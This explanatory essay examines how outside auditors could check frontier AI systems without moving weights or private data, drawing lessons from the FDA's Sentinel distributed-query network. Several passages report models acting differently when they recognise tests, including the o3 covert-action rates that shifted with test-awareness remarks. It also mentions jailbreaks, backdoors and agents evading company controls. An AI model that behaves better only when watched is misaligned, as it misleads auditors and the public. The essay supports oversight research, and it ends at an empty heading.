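# Auditing Frontier AI Systems Without Moving Proprietary Data or Weights

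## Why auditors and AI developers each have something to protect

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. In an audit, an outsider examines whether the company's claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet a standard. Financial auditors do comparable work every year on books the public never sees, but AI audits are harder to arrange because both sides have something to protect. The model, the data behind it and the records of how people use it are among the company's most valuable and private assets, and the auditor's test questions lose their value once the company has read them. Some researchers are therefore studying audits in which neither side hands its material to the other. The auditor sends a test or a record search to the company, whose computers run it and release only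 the result.

### Audits, evaluations and company reports

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example with a set of virology questions or a simulated office in which the model has a chance to cheat. Evaluations provide one kind of evidence for an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, and they want audits to cover the organisation that runs the model as well as the model itself. Suppose a company states that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack. An evaluator can attack the filters and count what gets through. An auditor would also ask whether staff can switch the filters off and how the company calculated its own figure.

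Much of what the public knows about frontier models comes from system cards, which are developers' reports on their own new models. Their writers have better access than almost any outsider, but they work for the company selling the model. Brundage and colleagues point to commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early, and to groupthink, which requires no bad faith. By their definition, full audits of frontier developers did not yet exist in January 2026. The closest example they found was a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, conducted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They count it among the first audits at the lowest of their four grades.

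### What the company holds

A frontier model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The company builds products around the weights by adding standing instructions, filters and tools, and one set of weights can be used in many products with different risks. The company also keeps records of what went into the model and what the model has done since. Auditors need different parts of this material to answer different questions.

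| Material | What it is | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers of the trained model | Does the model have an ability or a tendency that its answers conceal? |
| Inference code and settings | The software that runs the weights, with the standing instructions and safety filters | Do customers get the same model, with the same safeguards, as the one under test? |
| Training data | The text, images and human feedback from which the model learned | Did the model solve a problem or remember the answer? |
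| User logs | Stored requests and conversations of customers | How often do people get help with an attack in ordinary use? |
| Internal agent transcripts | Stored records of the instructions, words and actions of models at work inside the company | Have the company's own agents tried to get around its controls? |

The inventory that Brundage and colleagues drew up is much longer and runs to board minutes and casual conversations with staff.

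*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives a small example of why training data matters even to someone who only wants to test the model. Researchers once showcased GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for typesetting diagrams. This looks less impressive given that people had posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, which the training data may have included. The paper also notes that the form of access matters. A tool that checks whether a given book is in the data could settle a copyright complaint, but it would work poorly for someone who wants to find harmful material and does not yet know what to look for.

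Auditors can learn things from logs and transcripts that no test can show, because these records cover what happened in actual use, while a test covers only situations the tester thought of. Some systems may also run only inside the company, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and tests of the public product reveal nothing about those systems.

### Levels of access

Evaluators sort access to the model itself into three levels of depth. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of them.

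An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts and reads the responses. One success is enough to show that a model will write working malware, but a hundred refusals are much weaker evidence that it won't, because the next wording might succeed. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past safety training, and backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off.

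Grey-box access adds some internal signals. The usual example is log-probabilities, the model's scores for each possible next word or word fragment. An evaluator can use these scores to estimate how often a model would choose a dangerous answer, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times, but cannot tell from them why the model favors that answer. Charnock and colleagues also classify fine-tuning as grey-box access. This is a short round of further training on the evaluator's own examples, which can bring out an ability that safety training has hidden.

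White-box access lets an auditor examine everything in the model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Anthropic used this access on its own model Claude Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while detectors that read the activations found signs of the same suspicion 6.5% of the time, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). No black-box test could have revealed this difference. But an auditor cannot learn from the weights how many customers were harmed or whether a manager ignored a warning. Brundage and colleagues call access to logs, documents, source code and training data "outside-the-box". Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy, built for capability tests, does not include user logs.

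Researchers define "black-box" and "grey-box" access differently. Charnock and colleagues allow a black-box evaluator to see the model's written reasoning in some cases, while Brundage and colleagues class this as grey-box access. A contract that promises "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous unless it lists what the evaluator will be given.

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2024 about how deep an audit needs to go. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it carries less risk than deeper access and partly because its results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than this. Its core argument, according to a summary by Apollo Research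 (2024) under the same title, is that good behaviour is more reassuring when the evaluator also understands what produces it.

The claim that test results match ordinary behaviour has become harder to defend. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 during tests for covert misbehaviour. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. The effect in both directions supports the finding, although o3 is now an old model and Apollo Research, which earns its income from evaluations, would gain from deeper access. The experiment was impossible with black-box access because the experimenters had to rewrite the model's reasoning.

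### What outside evaluators get in 2026

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of evaluator access based on depth of access, information about the model, and time. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the Code doesn't define. The Code is more specific about time, setting a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

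At the start of 2026, most evaluators had black-box access or less. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly provide AL2, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. In practice, black-box access could be worse than the term suggests. Brundage and colleagues report very low query limits, models that changed mid-test, and providers that switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were busy. Evaluators may therefore not know which model their results describe.

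Nearly all of this access is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline, even when the evaluator is a government body. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, yet Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A few private evaluators have gained much deeper access. In October Anthropic began to give a METR team employee-like access, an arrangement known as an embedded assessment. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these fall short of what its chief executive had pledged. At the end of 2026, access therefore varies widely, depending mostly on what each developer chooses to offer.

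### What developers guard

The first fear is theft of the weights. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and the full model, weights included, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes the episode as accidental exposure. Because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, a developer might count any copy outside its own systems as lost.

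Shallower access also leaks information, but more slowly. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out undisclosed facts about a commercial model's internal dimensions. Outputs alone have some value to a rival. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have queried OpenAI's models on a large scale and trained its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues conclude that the risk varies by degree and that even black-box access carries some.

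Documents can also contain trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as examples of what the company considers too sensitive to publish. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers did not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

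User logs raise a different problem because they contain other people's secrets. Customers tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' business. Training data from a company's other services can contain similar information. Bucknall and colleagues note that data protection law, such as the EU's GDPR, may prevent a transfer even when the company is willing.

They also list motives that a developer would be less willing to state. Secrecy about training data helps in a copyright suit. Vagueness about model versions lets a company show evaluators a well-behaved model and sell customers a more useful one. An outsider whose request is refused usually cannot tell which motive is behind the refusal.

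### What auditors guard

A test question is useful only while the model has not been trained on it. After that, a high score may reflect memorisation, and nobody can tell from the score. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, kept separate collections. They tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one because every puzzle given to the model had to pass through a commercial company's servers.

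Some developers promise customers that they will store nothing. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could check whether a company keeps this promise. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often will not even guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data.

Knowing how a test works can be enough to cheat on it, even if the questions never leak. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run cleanly only then. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer would not need such signs. It usually knows when a test is under way, and it controls the machine. Auditors also have reason to keep tests secret because a thorough test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

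There is a reasonable case against auditors keeping their tests secret from developers. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that giving auditors deeper access to the model would bring many of the same benefits while compromising their independence less. That seems right when the auditors' problem is limited knowledge of the model, but deeper access does not fix a badly designed secret test. For that, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body should vet the evaluators.

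### Sending the question instead

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict formally. Let P be the set of things the developer wants to keep private, and R the set of things the evaluator requires from the developer. A privacy problem exists if P ∩ R is not empty, meaning that the evaluator requires something the developer wants to keep private. Similarly, let P′ be the set of things the evaluator wants to keep private, and R′ the set of things the developer requires from the evaluator. If P′ ∩ R′ is also not empty, the problem is mutual. They argue that external evaluation of proprietary models will not be reliable until both halves of the problem are solved, and that most earlier proposals addressed only the developer's half.

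The second overlap is looser than the first. A developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and handling sensitive material safely. Watching the queries is the easiest way to get it, but the developer has no real need for the test questions themselves. Another form of assurance might also be enough, which leaves room for a technical solution.

Without a way to audit a model that keeps both sides' material private, someone has to carry a risk. If the developer sends its weights to the auditor, it depends on the auditor's security for as long as the copy exists. If the auditor hands over its test, it has to trust the developer not to misuse it. The usual compromise is for the auditor to query the model on the developer's servers, which keeps the weights in place but reveals every question to the developer, so the auditor still has to trust it. Bucknall and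 colleagues also consider a neutral intermediary that can see everything from both sides. Developers would have to give up some control to it, and both parties would depend on its honesty and security.

The alternative is to leave the data where it is and send a program to analyze it. For example, an auditor who wants to know how many conversations set off a safety filter last month doesn't need to read them, because a program can count them inside the company and return the number. A query that runs where the records are kept and returns a summary is called a distributed query. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System uses distributed queries to study the side effects of medicines. Secret tests are harder to handle this way, because the auditor wants to keep the test questions from the company. Proposals for that case rely on secure enclaves, which are parts of a processor whose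 contents the machine's operator cannot read.

Both versions leave the computation on machines that the developer may well own and run. A frontier developer would be producing evidence about its own product, whereas an insurer that searches its patient records for a drug regulator usually has no drug of its own under review.

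## How drug regulators question records they do not hold

Clinical trials are usually too small and too short to reveal a medicine's rare or delayed side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long relied mainly on reports from doctors, patients and drug companies to find these effects after approval. Such reports can show that some people had strokes while taking a drug, but not how many people took it without having one, or how many of the strokes would have happened anyway. Health insurers have much of the missing information, because they pay for both the prescription and the hospital stay.

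In 2007 Congress required FDA to build a system that would look for drug risks in the records of 100 million people. FDA set up the Sentinel Initiative in response, and in 2016 it announced that the main part, the Sentinel System, was in full operation. The records stay with the system's data partners, which are mostly insurers and health care organisations. FDA has no direct access to the records, according to its *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. The Sentinel Operations Center, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute in Boston, writes the programs, sends them to the partners and combines the results.

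### Deciding whether the system can answer

When FDA approves a drug, it can require the manufacturer to keep studying a risk that the trials left open. Under section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA must first find that neither incoming reports nor Sentinel's core analysis system, ARIA (Active Risk Identification and Analysis), would be sufficient. If ARIA is sufficient, FDA must do the study there instead, as the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) explains.

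FDA staff decide by going through the parts of the study they have in mind. The records must identify the right patients, the drug they took and the harm in question. They must also include anything else that could distort the comparison, such as earlier illnesses, and ARIA's tools must be able to do the analysis. If something is missing, FDA notes what was missing and why.

For example, FDA judged ARIA sufficient for studying serious infections in patients taking ustekinumab, a Crohn's disease treatment that carries this risk because it suppresses part of the immune system. FDA did the study in ARIA, required none from the manufacturer, and concluded that the existing safety information was adequate. By the end of 2024, it had judged ARIA sufficient for 26 serious risks of 11 drugs and had finished assessing 16 of those risks, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment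 of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

The condition spares companies some studies. It also means that when regulators can't answer a question with Sentinel, the company that sells the drug may have to answer it.

### Turning a worry into a program

A case report described an infant who developed severe low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a heart medicine of the type called beta-blockers. Doctors were giving beta-blockers to children for various unapproved uses. FDA had little idea how many children took them or how often their blood sugar fell, so it used Sentinel to investigate both questions.

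*A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis* (Her, Malenfant and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for preparing such a question. A team from FDA and Sentinel first chooses the codes that will identify the drug and the harm, the patients to include, and the other characteristics to adjust for. The coordinating centre then assembles a query in the statistical language SAS, largely from reusable modules, tests it and posts it on a secure portal.

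The same query can run at every partner because each has converted a copy of its records to one layout, the Sentinel Common Data Model. This layout fixes which tables exist, what their columns mean and which codes may appear in them. Enrolment, the dates between which each person was insured, is central to the data model. Without those dates, an analyst could not tell whether a person with no claims for a year was healthy or had their care paid for by another insurer. AI companies' logs would also need common definitions.

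The portal notifies each partner that a query is waiting. The partner's staff download it, review it, run it behind their own firewall and look over the results before returning them. The centre cannot log in to a partner's machines, and the partners do not open a port or private network connection for it. In a survey by Her and colleagues, 11 of the 18 partners at the time reported that staff moved query files by hand between the computer that ran the analysis and the one connected to the portal.

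### What the partners send back

Each query comes with four folders. One holds the program and another holds the lists of codes it needs. The program writes its patient-level working file, without names, to the third folder, which stays with the partner. It writes the summary to the fourth, the only folder whose contents go to the coordinating centre.

The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* does allow person-level information to leave a partner when a question specifically needs it, provided the partner first removes names, addresses and other direct identifiers. Between 2022 and 2024, 11 analyses retrieved individual patients' histories. One followed an alert for a group of disorders of the brain's blood vessels, which came from an automated search of the records of people taking the migraine drug erenumab. Reviewers read the individual histories and thought the drug was unlikely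 to be the cause, a judgment they could not have made from the summary alone.

The centre usually gives FDA each partner's results as well as the total, but without the partners' names, so FDA can see that one partner's results differ from the others' but not which partner it is. The centre keeps these results for at least three years after a project ends. If FDA wants to use data from one Sentinel project in another, every partner involved must agree.

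### Quality checks and their limits

Most partners refresh their tables every three to twelve months. Before anyone uses the new version, the partner runs the coordinating centre's checking program, which tests more than 900 features of the data. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes three levels of checks. At Level 1, the program checks for missing tables, missing variables and invalid values. At Level 2, it compares the tables with one another, which would expose, for example, a prescription for a person who appears nowhere else. At Level 3, the centre's staff compare the new version with the previous one. The partner explains anything that looks odd and answers the centre's questions, and the centre then approves the data.

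All these checks apply to the partner's converted copy, which the centre does not compare with the original bills. If a partner's conversion software had always left out the claims from one chain of clinics, the tables could still be complete by the model's standards, agree with one another and look just like last year's.

The checks also cannot confirm that a diagnosis code is correct. A doctor may enter a code to justify a test that then rules the disease out. Researchers compare codes with medical charts to measure how often this happens. For progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, a validated set of rules for reading claims was correct for about 90% of the patients it identified. For some drugs, FDA still wanted either a chart review or rules developed on patients with multiple sclerosis, who would be taking those drugs.

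Accurate records can mislead too. In the spring of 2020 many people stayed away from doctors, so illnesses that would normally have produced a claim did not. To see how much this mattered, a Sentinel team used pandemic records to repeat a study of a drug already known to be associated with a particular outcome. A change in the known result would have given the team reason to suspect the records. The team found that health care use was most disrupted between March and July 2020, and suggested that later studies leave those months out or test how much they affect the result.

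A partner could easily deceive FDA despite these checks, because it runs the checking program itself and writes the explanations. That weakness is acceptable in Sentinel as long as its partners have no reason to make a drug look safe.

### Fitting one model to records in different places

Counting is enough to answer many questions. Sentinel's descriptive tools, which measure things like how many people take a drug and how many of them fall ill, produced more than 100 of the analyses from 2022 to 2024. Another 45 compared groups of patients. Comparisons are harder because people who take one drug may be older or sicker than those who take another. Regression is a standard way to adjust for such differences, but it normally requires all the patients' records in one table.

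For linear regression this turns out to be unnecessary. Let X be a table with one row per patient and one column per characteristic, including a column of ones for the baseline, and let y be the list of outcomes. The method chooses the coefficients b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The solution is

b = (X′X)⁻¹ X′y

where X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of X′X is one characteristic multiplied by another and added up over all patients. Each entry of X′y is a characteristic multiplied by the outcome and added up in the same way. A sum over all patients is just the first site's sum plus the second site's, and so on. If site k holds Xₖ and yₖ, it can therefore send only Xₖ′Xₖ and Xₖ′yₖ, and the centre computes

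b = (Σ Xₖ′Xₖ)⁻¹ Σ Xₖ′yₖ

This is the same estimate that pooled records would give, with no approximation, as long as no patient appears at two sites.

For example, two small sites might record each patient's dose, x, and a score for a side effect, y. Site A has three patients, with (x, y) equal to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6). Site B has two, with (3, 5) and (4, 6). Each site sends five numbers.

| Quantity | Site A | Site B | Total |
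|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sum of x | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Sum of x² | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Sum of y | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Sum of xy | 14 | 39 | 53 |

With a for the baseline and c for the effect of one unit of dose, the centre has two equations to solve:

5a + 10c = 20

10a + 30c = 53

The answer is a = 1.4 and c = 1.3, the same result as pooling the five patients in a single table. Averaging the sites' separate results would have given the wrong effect, 1.75, because Site A alone gives 2.5 and Site B alone gives 1.

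The example also shows how a summary can reveal individual patients' data. Only 3 and 4 add up to 7 and have squares that add up to 25, so the centre can work out both doses at Site B. It can then use the other two sums to work out the outcomes, 5 and 6. Real sites have far more patients, but their summaries can still reveal one patient's data. If only one patient at a site has a rare condition, and that condition has its own yes-or-no column, the sums for that column are that patient's own values.

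In *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks*, Her, Malenfant and colleagues (2020) warn that the coordinating centre could reconstruct records from the summaries it receives. They call the centre "semitrusted", meaning that the partners trust it with summaries but not with records, and rely on it not to do this.

When the outcome is yes or no, researchers generally use logistic regression. No single formula gives its coefficients, so the centre starts with a guess. Each site uses the guess to compute a weight and an adjusted outcome for every patient, and returns Xₖ′WₖXₖ and Xₖ′Wₖzₖ, where Wₖ holds the weights and zₖ the adjusted outcomes. The centre adds these up across sites, solves as before, and sends out the result as a better guess. The process repeats until no coefficient changes by more than a set amount. Cox regression, which models the time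 until an event, also takes several rounds.

Her and colleagues tried all three methods at three Sentinel partners, on 5,452 patients who had undergone one of two weight-loss operations. To check the results, they had the partners send de-identified patient-level data, pooled it, and ran ordinary regressions. The coefficients from the two approaches differed by at most 3.66 × 10⁻¹², which is slightly more than the 10⁻¹² in the paper's abstract but well within the team's tolerance of 10⁻⁶. One measure of the logistic model's fit was 0.6591 instead of 0.6592, because the sites had grouped individual predictions to protect privacy.

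The linear model took 441 seconds from start to finish, the logistic model 926 and the Cox model 1,016. On average, moving files took 89% of the time in each round. The team could have built a faster system, but it used programs that every partner already had because most Sentinel partners had been unwilling to install new software or change their machines.

The test was small, with three sites and 23 variables, but the algebra gives little reason to expect worse accuracy in larger ones. The close match between the distributed and pooled results shows that splitting up the calculation loses almost no accuracy. Errors in the records themselves would affect both results.

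### What the network has answered

In April 2024 the network contained 1.3 billion person-years of data (a person-year is one person followed for a year). About 128.7 million people were enrolled and adding new records. The number of people it has ever covered is less certain. The Sentinel Operations Center gives 371 million patient identifiers and a Sentinel Initiative presentation gives 500.1 million, but both figures can count people again when they change insurers.

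From 2016 to 2021, FDA took 133 safety concerns to ARIA, each pairing one product with one possible harm, and had completed 54 of the assessments by the end of that period. From 2022 to 2024, it worked on 86 studies across the whole Sentinel System. Those studies contributed to four label changes, one product withdrawal and five reviews of applications to sell a drug, and FDA presented Sentinel results at two meetings of its advisory committees. In 17 studies, FDA concluded that no action was needed at the time. This was the most common result, and how much reassurance it provides depends on whether each study could have found the harm.

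FDA combined the Sentinel results on beta-blockers with poison-centre data, published cases and incoming reports, and approved a label warning about low blood sugar for the whole class of drugs. The warning covers children and anyone else who cannot tell others about their symptoms.

Sentinel has also helped FDA remove restrictions. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, and for years FDA had required documented blood tests. The agency used Sentinel to find out how many patients were getting the tests and how often the blood disorder occurred. In November 2024 an advisory committee heard these findings along with other evidence and voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was not necessary for safe use. FDA ended the documentation requirement in June 2025.

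The system has been less productive when FDA has used it to look for unsuspected harms. Software called TreeScan searches patient records for any outcome that is unusually frequent among people who took a drug. In a pilot on semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, it flagged nausea, diarrhoea and constipation, which were already known side effects. By the end of 2024, FDA had opened formal inquiries into two alerts from such searches and closed both at the first stage.

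FDA publishes the results of ARIA analyses, along with the program code for those that test whether a drug causes harm, so other researchers can repeat the work on their own data. It is harder to follow a single concern from when it is first raised to the final decision, because there is no central public database of concerns and FDA redacts some of them. For example, the 2025 assessment lists an inquiry into hormonal contraceptives with the suspected harm redacted.

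### Why the system often cannot answer

Over the nine years that the two assessments cover, FDA considered ARIA for 579 safety concerns and found it insufficient for 333 (57.5%). The share was about the same in the first six years, when FDA found ARIA insufficient for 197 of 330 concerns, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024).

FDA generally documents the reasons for insufficiency when it is about to require a study from a company, which it mostly does at approval, so these findings do not give a failure rate for ordinary questions. Of the 134 findings from 2022 to 2024, 125 concerned drugs not yet on the market.

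The Sentinel Operations Center breaks down the causes for those three years. A concern can have several causes, and the count excludes concerns about pregnancy, which raise separate problems.

| What was missing | Safety concerns | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical data | 60 | Insurance claims lack details such as laboratory results and vital signs |
| Adequate codes for the condition | 43 | The coding systems do not describe it well enough |
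| A validated way to find the condition from codes | 25 | Researchers have yet to test the rules for finding it |
| Information from doctors' notes | 25 | The relevant facts exist only as free text |
| Enough observation time | 25 | Cancers can appear long after treatment |
| A link to another data source | 21 | Examples are causes of death and patients' own reports |
| Medicines bought over the counter | 9 | The purchase leaves no insurance claim |
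| Enough patients | 3 | Few people take the drug or have the condition |
| Inpatient data | 2 | Claims contain little about treatment during a hospital stay |
| A suitable analysis tool | 1 | ARIA's software could not do the analysis |

The obstacle was usually missing information, and hardly ever the size of the network. Insurers collect what they need to pay bills, so another large insurer would add millions of people without adding any blood pressure readings. The missing facts are often in hospitals' and doctors' own records.

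Sentinel has therefore begun to link claims to electronic health records. Two commercial sources cover more than 21 million people, and four academic institutions cover another 4.5 million. That is far fewer than the main network covers. Much of the useful detail is in free text, which software extracts with mixed success. In a project at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a program that searched notes scored 0.77 out of 1 for finding suicide attempts, but only 0.31 for finding unusual sleep-related behaviour.

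The new sources also relax the principle behind the rest of the system. Sentinel chose these partners partly because they could share raw data with its investigators under data use agreements. Where summaries from fixed tables were not enough, Sentinel has responded in part by letting researchers see more of the records.

### Funding and the European counterpart

Sentinel's future depends partly on the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees towards FDA's work. Congress renews the law every five years, and before each renewal FDA negotiates its commitments with the industry. The current agreement includes seven commitments on Sentinel and expires at the end of September 2027, and FDA plans to modernise the system through the next one. The companies whose products Sentinel studies therefore have some influence over its development, although they do not hold the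 records or run the queries. They can submit their own questions to part of the network through a foundation but, like FDA, do not get access to the partners' data.

The European Medicines Agency has a similar network, DARWIN EU, whose partners also analyse their own records and return summaries. Its common data model is OMOP. OMOP grew out of the same American demand for drug monitoring as Sentinel's model, but is now used much more widely. The two models differ mainly in how they handle codes. Sentinel's keeps them close to the form in which the doctor or hospital entered them, while OMOP translates them into a standard vocabulary so that one definition of a disease can work on records from many places. The translation can lose detail.

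Finster, Wenzel and Taghizadeh (2025), in *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*, rated four such models on twelve criteria. OMOP scored highest with 21 points and Sentinel's model lowest with 16, partly because Sentinel's is harder to convert to and from other formats. The criteria did not include suitability for any particular use, so the ratings do not show which model is better for studying drug safety. A European network has more to gain from translation, though, because its partners work in countries that record illnesses and prescriptions differently.

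## Which parts of the drug safety design fit AI developers

Much of Sentinel's design could work at an AI company, but how well it fits depends on what the auditor wants to know. Auditors may have questions about the training data or about stored records of what models have done, such as usage logs, incident reports and transcripts. They may also want to know how a model would behave in a situation that has never come up. Answering that requires running the model and creating new data, whereas Sentinel only analyses existing records.

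| Part of Sentinel | Stored records | Training data | Tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data partner | The developer, or another company that hosts the model | The developer | The developer, which runs the model |
| Common data model | Shared fields for time, account, product, model version and safety flags | Shared labels for the source, date and type of each text | A shared way to give a model tasks and store the transcripts |
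| Query | A program that counts or classifies conversations | A program that searches for particular texts or topics | A set of tasks with a scoring program |
| Summary | Counts and rates | Number of matches | Scores |
| Sufficiency decision | Do the logs record the harm? | Did the developer keep the data in searchable form? | Does the test predict ordinary behaviour? |

A coordinating centre would have the same job in every column, and no organisation does that job for AI yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is used. The forum also belongs to the companies that a centre would question. *Known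 Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes a better precedent. After a computer worm disrupted military and university networks in 1988, the US defence research agency DARPA and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate responses to software flaws. It is still running, with federal money and university staff.

The sufficiency decision may be the most useful part to copy. Like FDA, an AI regulator could use the stored records first and order a new test only if they were insufficient. The incentives would differ, though, because an AI developer decides what its own logs contain. It would have a reason to keep poor records if those ended the inquiry, but a reason to keep good ones if poor records led to a more expensive compulsory test.

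### Counting what is in the logs

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic ran something close to a Sentinel query. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote questions about people's conversations with its Claude models, and the company ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The researchers received categories and percentages but never saw a conversation. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people giving Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data.

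Insurance claims arrive as codes, which a program can count directly. Conversations are free text, so in the pilot Claude had to read and label each one first. A badly worded question could lead Claude to sort conversations into misleading categories, and the mistake was hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there worked badly on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

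Labelling errors matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain kind of dangerous help, and a labelling model catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a sample of 250,000, it would flag 25 real cases and about 2,500 false ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the pilot's open-ended categories to measure how common a harm is. Anthropic had checked the tool's accuracy on the topics of conversations, but not on judgments about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings.

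Researchers check Sentinel's diagnosis codes by reviewing patients' charts, and an AI company's conversation labels could be checked in a similar way. A few cleared reviewers could read a random sample of labelled conversations on the company's premises and estimate how often the labels are wrong. Some users would lose some privacy, but an auditor could then correct the count based on those labels or decide that the labels were too poor to use.

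A common data model for logs could build on existing token counts. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four large vendors already record how many tokens, or word fragments, each request uses, although they name the fields differently. Token counts measure use rather than harm. An auditor needs a measure of use to turn a number of incidents into a rate, much as Sentinel needs records of how long each patient was insured.

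The summaries need protection too. In the pilot, Anthropic dropped any category with too few conversations or accounts. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe a Google method that gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy for such summaries. Outside testers could not identify any user from the pilot's results, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that this does not rule out leaks, because the testers did not consider that someone might plant conversations to extract other people's information.

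### Searching the training data

A search of training data looks much like a Sentinel query. Training data is in one way easier to work with than usage logs, because it stops changing when training ends. An auditor could run a new query on the same data years later if the developer had kept it.

The answer, however, can be much harder to interpret, because training data don't show what a model learned from them. An auditor could not tell from a count of virology papers whether the model can help someone make a virus. The search works best when the auditor only needs to know whether a text is present, as in a copyright dispute or a check for leaked test questions. But then the summary may confirm that a particular document is in the collection, which is the kind of detail Sentinel's summaries are meant to hide. A rule about which searches an auditor may run would help more than a minimum group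 size.

Proposals modelled on drug regulation have mostly called for documents instead of searches. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends that regulators compel developers to document and disclose their datasets. A developer can write this documentation without letting anyone check it against the files. A query would let the auditor check it, at least for the texts the auditor thinks to look for.

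### Testing behaviour is closer to a clinical trial

A clinical trial is the nearest counterpart in drug regulation to a test of a model's behaviour. The company that makes the drug or medical device designs the trial and sends the plan to FDA. Once FDA has approved the plan, the company commissions the trial and submits the results, and FDA can inspect its records and premises. Drug regulators already rely on evidence that companies produce about their own products, partly because they agree the method beforehand and can examine how the results were produced.

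An AI regulator could copy both safeguards, but it would have to keep more of the plan secret, because a developer that knows the test questions can train the model on them. A drug works the same way even if the company knows every detail of the trial.

A drug's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, but some models behave better when they appear to recognise a test. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, notes that logs avoid this problem because a model in ordinary use has no test to recognise. But logs cover only situations that users have already created, and an auditor may most want to know about one that nobody has tried. To partly address test recognition, the auditor can build tests from real requests and compare the model's answers with its logged answers to similar requests. If the model is noticeably more careful in the test, the auditor should give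 the test less weight.

### The data holder is the company on trial

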